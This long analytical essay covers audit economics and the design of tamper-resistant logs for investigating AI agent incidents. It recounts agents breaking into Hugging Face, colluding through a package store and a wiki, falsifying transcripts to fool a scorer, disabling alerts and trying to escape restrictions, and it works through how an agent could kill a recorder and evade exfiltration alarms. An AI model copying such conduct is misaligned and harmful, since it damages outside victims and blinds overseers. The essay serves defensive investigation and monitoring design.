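If agents respond to incentives, random checks should discourage misconduct. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examined this idea in an October 2026 working paper. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes their model, in which a provider gives an agent its objective and decides how often to inspect its actions. The agent can take an authorised path or an unauthorised one, and it can spend effort on hiding an unauthorised choice. Agents differ in type, so an audit rate that deters one may not deter another.

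More frequent audits deter some agents from breaking the rules, but they also give the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide what they did. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the chance of an audit, *F* the penalty, *c* the cost of concealment, and *d* the chance that an audit still finds a concealed violation. An unconcealed violation is certain to be found in an audit. Then:

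expected cost of violating openly = p × F

expected cost of violating and concealing = c + (p × d × F)

Each agent chooses the option that loses it fewer points, and breaks the rules only if it would gain more points than that option loses. Suppose three agents would gain 4, 7 and 12 points from a violation, and each would lose 6 points by concealing it. In the first two rows of the table, an audit has a 10% chance of finding a concealed violation.

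| Situation | Cost if open | Cost if concealed | Who violates | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% audited, penalty 100 | 5 | 6.5 | Agents 7 and 12, openly | 5% |
| 20% audited, penalty 100 | 20 | 8 | Agent 12, concealed | 2% |
| 20% audited, penalty 10,000, agent can erase all evidence | 2,000 | 6 | Agents 7 and 12, concealed | 0% |
| 5% audited, penalty 300, concealment has no effect | 15 | 21 | Nobody | None to find |

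With four times as many audits, one agent stops violating and the other starts hiding its violations. The provider now finds 2% of violations instead of 5%, and might take the drop as good news although one of the two violators is still active. In the third row, the penalty is a hundred times larger but makes no difference, because an agent that can erase everything never incurs it. The last row has no violations despite few audits, because the record survives whatever the agent does.

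Gans and Holden identify three conditions under which infrequent random audits deter every type of agent in their model. Evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to build a large enough penalty into the agent's objective. An independent record helps meet the first condition. The second may be hard to meet. The six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour when evaluated.

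OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be right, but Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from the monitor missing more misconduct.

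The model also covers tasks that an agent can't complete within the rules. Suppose completion earns 10 points, stopping earns nothing, and an audit that finds a violation only takes away the 10 points. An agent with a 5% chance of being caught averages 9.5 points by cheating, so it cheats. Credit for stopping and reporting the problem would change that calculation. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which trained a model to work for long periods without giving up. The blogger TheZvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that this OpenAI model sometimes tried to break out of its restricted environment when it reached the limits.

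All this is theoretical. Gans and Holden did not test their proposals on working agents, and real agents may not weigh gains against penalties at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement have no simple equivalents for AI agents. A fine deters an employee who wants to keep the money, but a penalty can affect an agent only if training or programming makes the agent take it into account. Developers also can't yet be sure what a model has learned from a penalty. It might learn to avoid violations in general, or only the ones that auditors find.

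### Why the traces are still worth keeping

Despite these weaknesses, agents' traces can contain evidence of why an agent acted that the storage, network and scheduler records lack. Those records can show that agent B read a checkpoint at 02:14 and that a similar volume of data left its host six minutes later, but not whether agent B was following the researcher's instructions, had misunderstood them, or had obeyed a malicious sentence in a file. The only sign of that sentence might be in the trace, in the text a tool returned just before the copy.

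The agencies describe agents' outputs as "some of the few concrete data points" for monitoring behaviour, and OpenAI relies on them heavily. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a monitoring system in which one model had reviewed tens of millions of interactions by the company's internal coding agents. In July 2026, OpenAI said that monitored internal use had revealed unwanted behaviour in a long-running model that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and later restored access. The explanation of the October incidents presumably also came from traces, because a storage log could not show that an agent had considered keeping a safeguard. If the harness had condensed the conversation with Sol, the instruction 82 messages earlier might have been lost, and the missing alerts would have been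 much harder to explain.

A sensible way to use a trace is to treat it as testimony. An investigator takes a witness's account seriously, notes what the witness could have known and might want to hide, and checks what can be checked. Suppose agent B's trace contains four statements about the night:

| Statement in the trace | Independent record to check it against | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
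| "I read one checkpoint" | The storage service's reads and byte counts | Copies kept in other places |
| "I ran the evaluation" | The scheduler's job record; scores in the results database | Whether the agent also did something else |
| "I sent nothing outside the cluster" | Network records from a separate collector | What any recorded transfer contained |
| "My instructions allowed this" | The original instructions, saved when the researcher submitted the job | Why the agent read them as it did |

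The agencies recommend comparisons of this kind, with several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs and flag differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did. The comparison requires the trace, and an investigator can use any difference to decide where to look. A difference doesn't prove deceit, because the agent may have made a mistake or a clock may be wrong.

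An agent's confessions also need checking. When the user in the planning session complained, the agent admitted that it had made up all the decisions. The admission was true, but language models often apologise when accused, sometimes for things they didn't do, so the sixteen empty results are better evidence.

How much of a trace needs checking depends largely on where it is stored. When a model runs on separate machines from its harness, as in Codex, the service that runs the model receives every prompt and produces every reply. The agent can't alter or delete a copy saved there, even if it has root on its own host. That copy would show that the model issued a request to open checkpoint 91000 at 02:14. It would be weaker evidence of what happened next, because the service receives the result of a command only from the host that ran it. If someone with root on that host sent back "file not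 found" while copying the file, the service would save the false answer, and only the storage service's own record would show that the file had been read.

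## What evidence the investigations of 2026 relied on

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and investigators had to compare the agents' traces with other records. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions by misusing an internal store of software packages, where they also left each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

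Three groups reconstructed the break-in. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and later a detailed timeline, which Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

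| Investigator | Main records | What it was best placed to establish | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security alerts, network records, saved storage from the package store, agents' transcripts | Where the activity began, which models took part, what had happened since April | A direct view of Hugging Face's systems |
| Hugging Face | Agents' logs from an outside machine; its own platform logs | What the agents reached and copied | At first, any idea of whose agents they were |
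| METR and Redwood | Messages between agents; about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning | How the agents divided the work and why they joined in | Events outside the dates OpenAI chose; access to the main model |

### Logs from a machine the agents controlled

The agents attacked from a computer that a third party was renting from the cloud provider Modal. They had taken it over and obtained root access. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that computer. It recovered records of about 17,600 actions, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes, and matched them with its own platform's logs.

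The log from the rented machine is weak evidence on its own, because the agents could have rewritten it. It is much stronger when the platform logs show the same request at the same moment, because the agents would have had to alter both to fake it. They may have been able to do so, since OpenAI found that they had gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of the clusters connected to Hugging Face. An action missing from both logs would also be missing from the count, and Hugging Face claims only to have counted the actions it could recover.

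The companies' timelines don't quite match. The first action Hugging Face recovered is from 02:28 on 9 July, but OpenAI's timeline has the agents first running code on the rented machine at 08:30. Hugging Face probably also counted the ordinary submissions the agents made to the evaluation software on that machine before the takeover.

Most of the 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so a log of only successful actions would have omitted most of them. The log also needed to include each command's parameters. Every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service included a setting that made the service simulate the command without carrying it out. Without the parameters, an investigator would have mistaken these simulations for real attempts to destroy things.

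Hugging Face used AI models to read the log. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than days, and running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

### What the agents told one another

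Hugging Face could see what the agents took, and inferred that they wanted the solutions to the test. OpenAI also describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and concluded instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many agents had been given impossible tasks, and some had already worked out the secret that would count as the answer. They thought the scorer would also check how they had got it.

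The files the agents copied fit either explanation, so the platform logs couldn't have shown which was correct. An agent's stated reasons may be wrong, but these agents gave theirs to other agents whose help they wanted, so they had little reason to disguise their aim.

METR's team had a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. These contained more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The messages also showed that one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and that some of those agents passed on parts of the work. A network log would have shown 1,200 programs contacting the same package store, which was the store's intended use.

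OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They originally had two days and a smaller set of transcripts, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. The final set still lacks a small share of the activity, partly because agents also used other message boards.

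No one could read that much text in six days, so the team relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which it describes as often unreliable. It used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The other, an internal research model, had done most of it. OpenAI had shut that model down and locked away its weights, which was a sensible way to contain it but meant the team couldn't question it or rerun it from points in the transcripts.

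### False output in the transcripts

Many of the agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them, though OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small tests. They couldn't rule out better-hidden cases, and their AI classifier had missed some that they found in other ways.

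OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This appears to conflict with METR's finding. OpenAI may mean that no agent edited a transcript after the harness had saved it, which could be true of all 96. The harness correctly recorded the output from the agent's machine, but the agent had arranged for that output to be false, so write-once storage or a hash tree would have preserved the false output.

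The agents had to prepare the deception through tool calls that the transcripts also recorded, so METR's team could find evidence of it. But when an agent's container (its isolated workspace) restarted, the transcript lost its most recent part. Some agents tried to cause restarts deliberately. The team saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July, but a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it had happened.

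### Warnings that OpenAI already had

OpenAI had evidence of the problem weeks before the break-in:

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | No wider response reported |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led responders to an ExploitGym run and the agents' message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
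| 5 July | The package store had crashed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, saved its storage and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

The alerts worked, unlike those that an OpenAI agent turned off in October, and on 27 June the responders correctly identified the cause. Yet OpenAI concedes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know that the message board existed or understand the significance of agents communicating. Two groups of employees had already seen the board by then.

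The storage that responders saved on 5 July later helped OpenAI date the agents' first file in the package store to 20 April and their first message to 12 May. Wiping and rebuilding the store would have been the quickest way to get it running again, but it might have destroyed those records before anyone knew what they meant. Two weeks after the storage was saved, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the hosts that the agents had taken over. It reports preserving the agents' files from an outside storage account, but doesn't mention copying the hosts' disks first.

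The alert that finally started the full investigation came at 12:03 on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent might have been able to use those credentials to interfere with the monitoring or send it false readings, though OpenAI doesn't report that any did. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

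OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but the staff who received the June alert let the run continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which may matter more than the new monitoring.

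### How two companies found that they had the same case

On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model the attacker had used. The next day OpenAI, whose own servers already held records of the attack, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Investigators can easily connect records within one company through shared account names and job numbers, but to connect records from two companies they need something else that both have recorded. In this case, it was a set of stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison's summary of a talk by OpenAI,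 that reply made OpenAI realise that the two incidents were one.

Hugging Face then confirmed that the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store both appeared in its evidence. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found that name, but if it was before 16 July, its files already contained the answer.

The link depended on luck, because the agents had left the credentials where OpenAI could find them and both companies had kept records of which credentials were involved. If the agents had deleted the files, OpenAI would probably have had to search its transcripts for references to Hugging Face, and it had no particular reason to do that until it suspected its own models.

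### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

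The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, but nobody had noticed the incidents in them. The company acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the incidents either.

The search behind the figure of 141,006 was incomplete. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents to do the search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR's outside review, which had not yet started, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

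Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude read those in the second. The first stage was crude, but it didn't require anyone to know in advance which runs had been connected. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful test of the search, but four are too few to estimate how often it misses one.

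Anthropic also revised its July explanation that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. To check, researchers restarted the model Claude Mythos 5 from points in the saved transcript and edited the evidence it was shown. Clearer signs that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

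Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A monitor that checked the network addresses would not have relied on that argument.

### Messages on a forgotten wiki

Outside researchers had no access to any company's logs when they investigated another group of agents. On their site, collusion.wiki, they published about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a series of timed questions to look up online, and OpenAI had apparently intended them to read the internet but not write to it. From 24 May, however, they used an old German-language wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face.

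The wiki's administrator had been deleting the agents' pages, but the wiki's edit history still contained them, so the researchers could rebuild most of the deleted pages. The history was an independent record because OpenAI couldn't change it and, as far as is known, neither could the agents.

The wiki saved only edits longer than 64 characters, and another site that the agents used saved only those longer than 100. These limits presumably save space by dropping spelling and punctuation corrections, but they can easily also drop an answer to a quiz question or a request for help. The first message in OpenAI's package store, in which an agent asked others to upload a missing file, might well have fallen under the limit. A few of the deleted pages cannot be recovered.

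It was harder to establish who ran the agents than what they had done, because anyone can call themselves "OpenAIResearcher" on a wiki. The network addresses, which the wiki publishes, were better evidence. Of about 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for its own web-reading tool. Together with the scale of the activity, this makes a good case that the agents were running inside OpenAI, but it is still an inference.

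The addresses also suggest that OpenAI found out about the agents' use of the wiki. On 21 June, 13 addresses registered to the company began visiting the pages in a pattern that looked human, and the agents' regular edits stopped a day later. If the researchers are right about those visitors, some OpenAI employees knew, six days before the on-call staff decided to let the ExploitGym run continue, that agents were coordinating through an outside website. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's explicitly mentions the wiki. Without access to the agents' reasoning, the outside researchers couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

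### How many days were left

Whether a victim can still investigate depends on a simple subtraction:

days left = retention period − days until the victim finds out

OpenAI told Australia about access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 84 days after it happened. If the relevant log entries were kept for 90 days, as the North American grid standard requires for logins, investigators would have had six days to find and save the earliest ones.

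| Event | Who found out, and when | Delay | Left in a 90-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 2 days | 88 days |
| The same break-in | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days | 81 days |
| Access to Medicare | Australia, from OpenAI | 84 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incidents, in April | The victims, from 27 July | 88 to 117 days | 2 days at most |
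| Anthropic's fourth incident, in January | Anthropic, in August | At least 182 days | Nothing |

The delays in the last two rows are ranges or minimums because Anthropic gave only the months. A victim of the January incident would have needed more than six months of logs. M-26-14, which replaced M-21-31 in May 2026, requires US agencies to keep logs searchable for only six months and retrievable for a year. An agency following it could therefore have moved its January entries to an archive by August.

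Hugging Face did best because it detected the intrusion itself. In the other cases, a developer had records of the access but hadn't read them or hadn't passed the news on. The developers' transcripts survived these delays. The victims' logs were at greater risk, because a victim has no reason to make a special copy of its logs until it knows that something happened. Reporting deadlines don't solve this problem, since they normally run from the day a company learns of an incident. Anthropic told the victims of its first three incidents within four days of starting its review, but that was about three months after the earliest incidents.

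Even OpenAI might have lost evidence under a 90-day retention limit. The record of the agents' first file, from 20 April, would have expired on 19 July, the day of the alert that led to the full investigation.

### Which records carried the reconstructions

Most of the detail came from agent-written logs, which were also the easiest evidence to falsify. Investigators could rely on them as much as they did because others held overlapping records, such as Hugging Face's platform logs or the wiki's edit history. The logs were also more useful because the agents weren't writing for investigators. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wanted to falsify transcripts meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. Agents that expected a human investigation might leave much less useful messages.

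Missing logs explain only a small part of what went wrong. The wiki discarded short edits and some transcripts lost their latest entries in restarts, but the long delays had other causes. Anthropic had the January transcript for at least six months before anyone read it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had both its own records and the public disclosure by 17 July, but took three more days to connect them. In June, OpenAI staff had read the alert and connected it to the right test, but decided not to stop the run.

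More logging would not have helped much in those three cases, and it might have made the first one worse by adding to the logs already there. Anthropic needed a complete list of the runs that could reach the internet, and OpenAI needed a rule for who can stop a test and when. An auditor can ask to see both, although neither is a log.

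## Who should hold the log: guidance and designs of late 2026

Three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, three US agencies (the NSA, NIST and CISA) published advice on preparing for similar incidents. The NSA lists it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, dated 16 October 2026.

"Super intelligence" in this title means AI. President Trump made it the government's term on 29 September in an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now use "super intelligence" or "SI" in their reports and websites as far as the law allows (text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so a system doesn't have to outperform people to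 count (MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*).

### What the agencies ask for

The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Operators should monitor the model, the harness, the host and the network, and prevent agents from reaching or interfering with the logs. This rules out the common practice of storing an agent's trace in a text file that the agent's account can edit. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that operators should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs sufficient to reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning.

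After an incident, operators should also preserve the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints, the machines' environments and records of any rejected actions, as far as the investigation needs them. Rejected actions are easy to overlook because they did no damage, but most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered had failed, and investigators needed them to understand the attack.

Operators should have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting the agents, they should confirm that logging works and that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. In the running example, the developer could put a dummy checkpoint in storage, repeat the agent's commands from 02:14 to 02:20, and see whether the right records arrive and the alarm sounds.

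The agencies expect operators to use AI to read the logs, but they want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them. METR's team had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack the team was investigating. Operators should also assume that an agent's output may contain text designed to manipulate the AI system monitoring it, so that system shouldn't have permission to delete the logs it reads.

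It can be difficult to tell from the logs whether the practices apply. They cover "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a file counts as instructed by an attacker, so its actions fall outside this definition. If the agent in the running example copied the checkpoint outside the cluster, the storage and network records would look the same whether it acted uninstructed or followed an attacker's instruction. The investigator would need the text that the agent read just before copying the checkpoint, which is probably only in its trace.

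The National Law Review says to keep agents away from the logs, but does not say the same of administrators or the developer. A developer could therefore satisfy the request for tamper-resistant logs by putting every record on a locked server that only the developer could unlock. The practices may still matter in court, since the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable design and deployment.

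### Missing identity records and an old manual

The co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies left out an important layer. Practice 3.2 lists the model, harness, host and network, but not identity records, OAuth grants or the tokens that programs use to sign in to services. Agents act through these grants and tokens, and other systems record their use.

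The criticism is partly fair. The document does refer to a report by NIST and CISA on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but protecting a token is different from recording who used it. Without the identity provider's records, an investigator couldn't trace the 02:14 read from agent B through agent A to the researcher. Operators also need these records to follow the agencies' advice to revoke the credentials under their control that an agent accessed.

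Mitiga's co-founder also objects that the practices address developers but not the companies their agents break into. He cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach of three companies by Google's Gemini, which Google took about four months to confirm. If logs were kept for 90 days, the police would have had 18 days left to save theirs, and the three companies' logs of the breach would already have been deleted.

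NIST's manual on logging doesn't help with agents. It dates from 2006, and NIST's (2023) draft revision is a planning playbook. *Log Management* (2021), a NIST web page last updated in November 2025, says that the draft doesn't cover how to implement logging technology and that NIST was still reviewing public comments. The draft also drew on M-21-31, the federal memorandum that OMB has since rescinded.

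After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI. The manual could gain material on events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data, and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST has set no deadlines. Participants wanted records of agents' reasoning as well as their actions. They pointed out that AI systems can respond differently to similar inputs, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports. A good record made at the time therefore matters more than it would for ordinary software.

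### A design for the running example

The following design applies methods described earlier to a cluster of 10,000 hosts. It would meet the agencies' requests and also protect against administrators. Six kinds of system send their records to a log service, which a separate security team runs with its own accounts and identity provider.

| Sender | What it sends | When | Response if it goes silent |
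|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Sign-ins, grants to agents, credentials issued | Immediately | Issue no new credentials |
| Scheduler | The job, its original instructions, its hosts | Immediately | Start no new jobs |
| Recorder on each host | Program starts, privilege changes, file openings, count of lost records | Every second | Cut the host off from storage and the internet |
| Service that runs the model | Prompts, replies, tool calls, returned results | At each step | Pause the agent |
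| Storage service | Agent, grant, file, bytes | Before releasing any data | Release no checkpoints |
| Network collector | Addresses and bytes for each connection | Every ten seconds | Close outside connections |

Each sender has a credential that only lets it add records. The log service adds the arrival time to each record, which helps investigators correct for errors in the sender's clock, and saves the record in write-once storage.

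The service then has to commit to the records. If each of 10,000 hosts produces 100 events a second, the service receives a million records a second. Adding each record to a hash tree would be wasteful, so every host batches its records and sends one hash a second. The tree then grows by 10,000 entries a second, slightly fewer than Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled in 2009 on one processor core, with another machine doing the signing.

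Proofs remain small. A year has about 315 billion batches, so an investigator needs 39 hashes to prove that a batch is in the tree and seven more to prove that a record is in the batch:

(39 + 7) × 32 bytes = 1,472 bytes

Once a minute, the log service signs a tree head and sends it to five outside witnesses. Readers accept the head only if at least four witnesses have signed it. The head also includes the number of hosts reporting, so if that number falls from 10,000 to 9,000 for 15 minutes, the witnesses know that part of the log is missing without seeing any records.

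No single group should hold all the keys:

- A host holds only its current key for authenticating records and erases it after use. The security team holds the starting key.
- A hardware module that never releases its key signs the tree heads. The security team can use the module but not copy the key.
- The witnesses hold their own signing keys outside the company.
- The log service encrypts sensitive records. Decrypting them requires one key share from the security team and one from the legal department or an outside auditor.

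Nobody can delete a record before its set date. After that, two people in different departments must approve the deletion, and the log records their decision. Either approver or the auditor can extend the date when an investigation begins.

At 02:14, the agent requests the checkpoint. The storage service checks the agent's grant, sends the log service a record of the request, and waits for confirmation before releasing the first byte. It sends the total number of bytes when the read ends. By 02:15, the witnesses have signed a tree head that covers the request.

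At 02:20:00 the agent gets root, and five seconds later it kills the recorder. The records of how it got root have mostly left the host by then, because the exposure interval is about a second. The host should send a heartbeat every ten seconds. It misses those due at 02:20:10 and 02:20:20, and the cluster automatically cuts it off. If the outside connection carries one gigabit a second and the agent started copying as soon as it had killed the recorder, it has sent:

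15 seconds × 125 MB = 1.9 GB

This is about 0.2% of an 800 GB checkpoint.

A more careful agent would keep the recorder running and feed it false records. The heartbeats would continue, but the copy would take an hour and 47 minutes, and the network collector would detect it. An alarm set to sound when 10 GB has gone to an unapproved address would sound after 80 seconds. The agent could avoid that alarm by sending slightly less than 10 GB a day for about 80 days, so the collector should also add up transfers over longer periods.

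Automatic cut-offs will also stop legitimate jobs. Lablup's 63 hosts averaged one automatic restart a day. If restarts increase in proportion to the number of hosts, a cluster of 10,000 would have about 160 a day, or one every nine minutes, and many of them would interrupt the recorder. No security team could investigate every one. A reasonable rule is to alert a person only if a host has stopped logging while the storage service or the network collector still records activity from it, since a crashed host wouldn't produce any.

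### What to do with 43 terabytes a day

The agencies want enough detail to reconstruct what an agent did, and the cost of keeping that much depends on the size of the cluster. If each event takes 500 bytes, the hosts produce:

10,000 hosts × 100 events × 500 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 43.2 TB a day

A year of these logs comes to 15.8 petabytes. CISA's recent guide says keeping all such data in expensive storage long term is "often unnecessary and unsustainable", as Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reports. CISA distinguishes data that analysts can search immediately, data they can retrieve from an archive, and data that nobody may alter because it could serve as evidence. According to Zorz, CISA also warns against keeping the only permanent copy in the search system, which may simplify records as it takes them in.

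The table applies this advice to the cluster, using the federal minimum of six months searchable and one year retrievable. The mix of events is a plausible assumption.

| Record | Events per host per second | Volume a day | Searchable copy, six months | Archive, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins, program starts, privilege changes, checkpoint access, outside connections | 5 | 2.2 TB | In full | In full, write-once |
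| Connections inside the cluster | 14 | 6.0 TB | Hourly totals for each pair of hosts | In full |
| Other file operations | 80 | 34.6 TB | One summary per program per minute | In full |
| Repeated health checks and debugging messages | 1 | 0.4 TB | Dropped | Dropped, except for a daily count |

If each host runs 50 programs and exchanges data with 100 other hosts, the searchable copy grows by about 2.5 TB a day instead of 43 TB. Two thousand agents that each write 50 MB of traces a day add only 0.1 TB, so the developer can keep those traces in full.

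The arrangement costs about $4.9 million a year, assuming monthly prices of $20 per terabyte for the archive and $200 per terabyte for searchable storage. That is about 0.35% of the $1.4 billion a year it would cost to rent the cluster's 80,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each. CISA's warning about cost fits a small federal agency better than a leading AI developer, which would struggle to justify deleting original records after a week to save money.

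The result depends heavily on the number of events. A busy host can produce 5,000 records a second instead of 100. If every host did, the cluster would generate 2.2 petabytes a day, and a year's archive would cost about $190 million, or more than 13% of the rent. The developer would have to record fewer kinds of file operation or use a more compact format. Nitro's records averaged 24 bytes in one test, which would cut the daily volume to about 100 terabytes.

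The developer can't keep every checkpoint as evidence either, because nine a day at 800 GB each would add 2.6 petabytes a year. It can store a hash of each checkpoint and keep full copies only of those involved in an incident, provided it notices the incident before they are due to be deleted.

### Private and secret records

A complete log also records in detail what employees do at work. Agents' traces may contain unpublished research, customer data, or passwords that an agent stole from another company. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop recognised a conflict between preserving such records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new practices with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident.

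A company may have to delete personal data that it has put in write-once storage, which prevents deletion. One solution is to encrypt each group of records with its own key and put only hashes of the encrypted records in a hash tree. Destroying the key makes the records unreadable but leaves every proof valid. An auditor can still confirm, for example, that the storage service logged something at 02:14 and that nobody has changed it since.

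A developer could misuse this method to destroy an embarrassing record and call it privacy protection. An outside party should therefore hold a backup of the key, and no one should be able to destroy the key without that party's agreement. The log should also record the reason for destroying it.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, because most questions from outsiders don't require the full log. If the storage service flags checkpoint reads, the developer can prove how many there were on a given night without showing the rest of the log. The developer can also replace employees' names with codes and let the auditor ask for a name only when a record looks suspicious. For agents' traces, the auditor may have to work at the developer's offices, as METR's team did at OpenAI. This keeps the traces on site, but it also lets the developer control which machines and files the auditor sees.

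### Comparing the custodians

How well these measures work depends on who runs the log service. The table compares the likely custodians against the four parties that might want to change a record.

| Custodian | Outside intruder | Cluster administrator | The developer itself | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Weak, since a stolen account may reach both cluster and log | None | None | Weak, since agents often run under the team's accounts |
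| Separate security team | Good with separate accounts | Good | None | Good, unless agents also work for the security team |
| Cloud provider | Good, unless the intruder breaks into the provider | Good with locked storage | Partial, since the developer chooses what to log | Good |
| Outside auditor with a full copy | Good, though the copy is another target | Good | Good for records already sent | Good |
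| Outside witness with tree heads only | Reveals changes but can't restore records | Same | Same, and only for records already in the tree | Same |

A research team knows what its jobs were meant to do and can spot a strange one quickly, so it should have a searchable copy of the logs, but it should not hold the copy that serves as evidence.

Moving the log to a separate security team makes the largest difference for the least effort. Neither an intruder who controls the cluster nor a dishonest cluster administrator can then reach the log with cluster credentials. The security team's administrators remain a risk, but write-once storage reduces it. The team still works for the developer, and its managers could order it to leave a log switched off.

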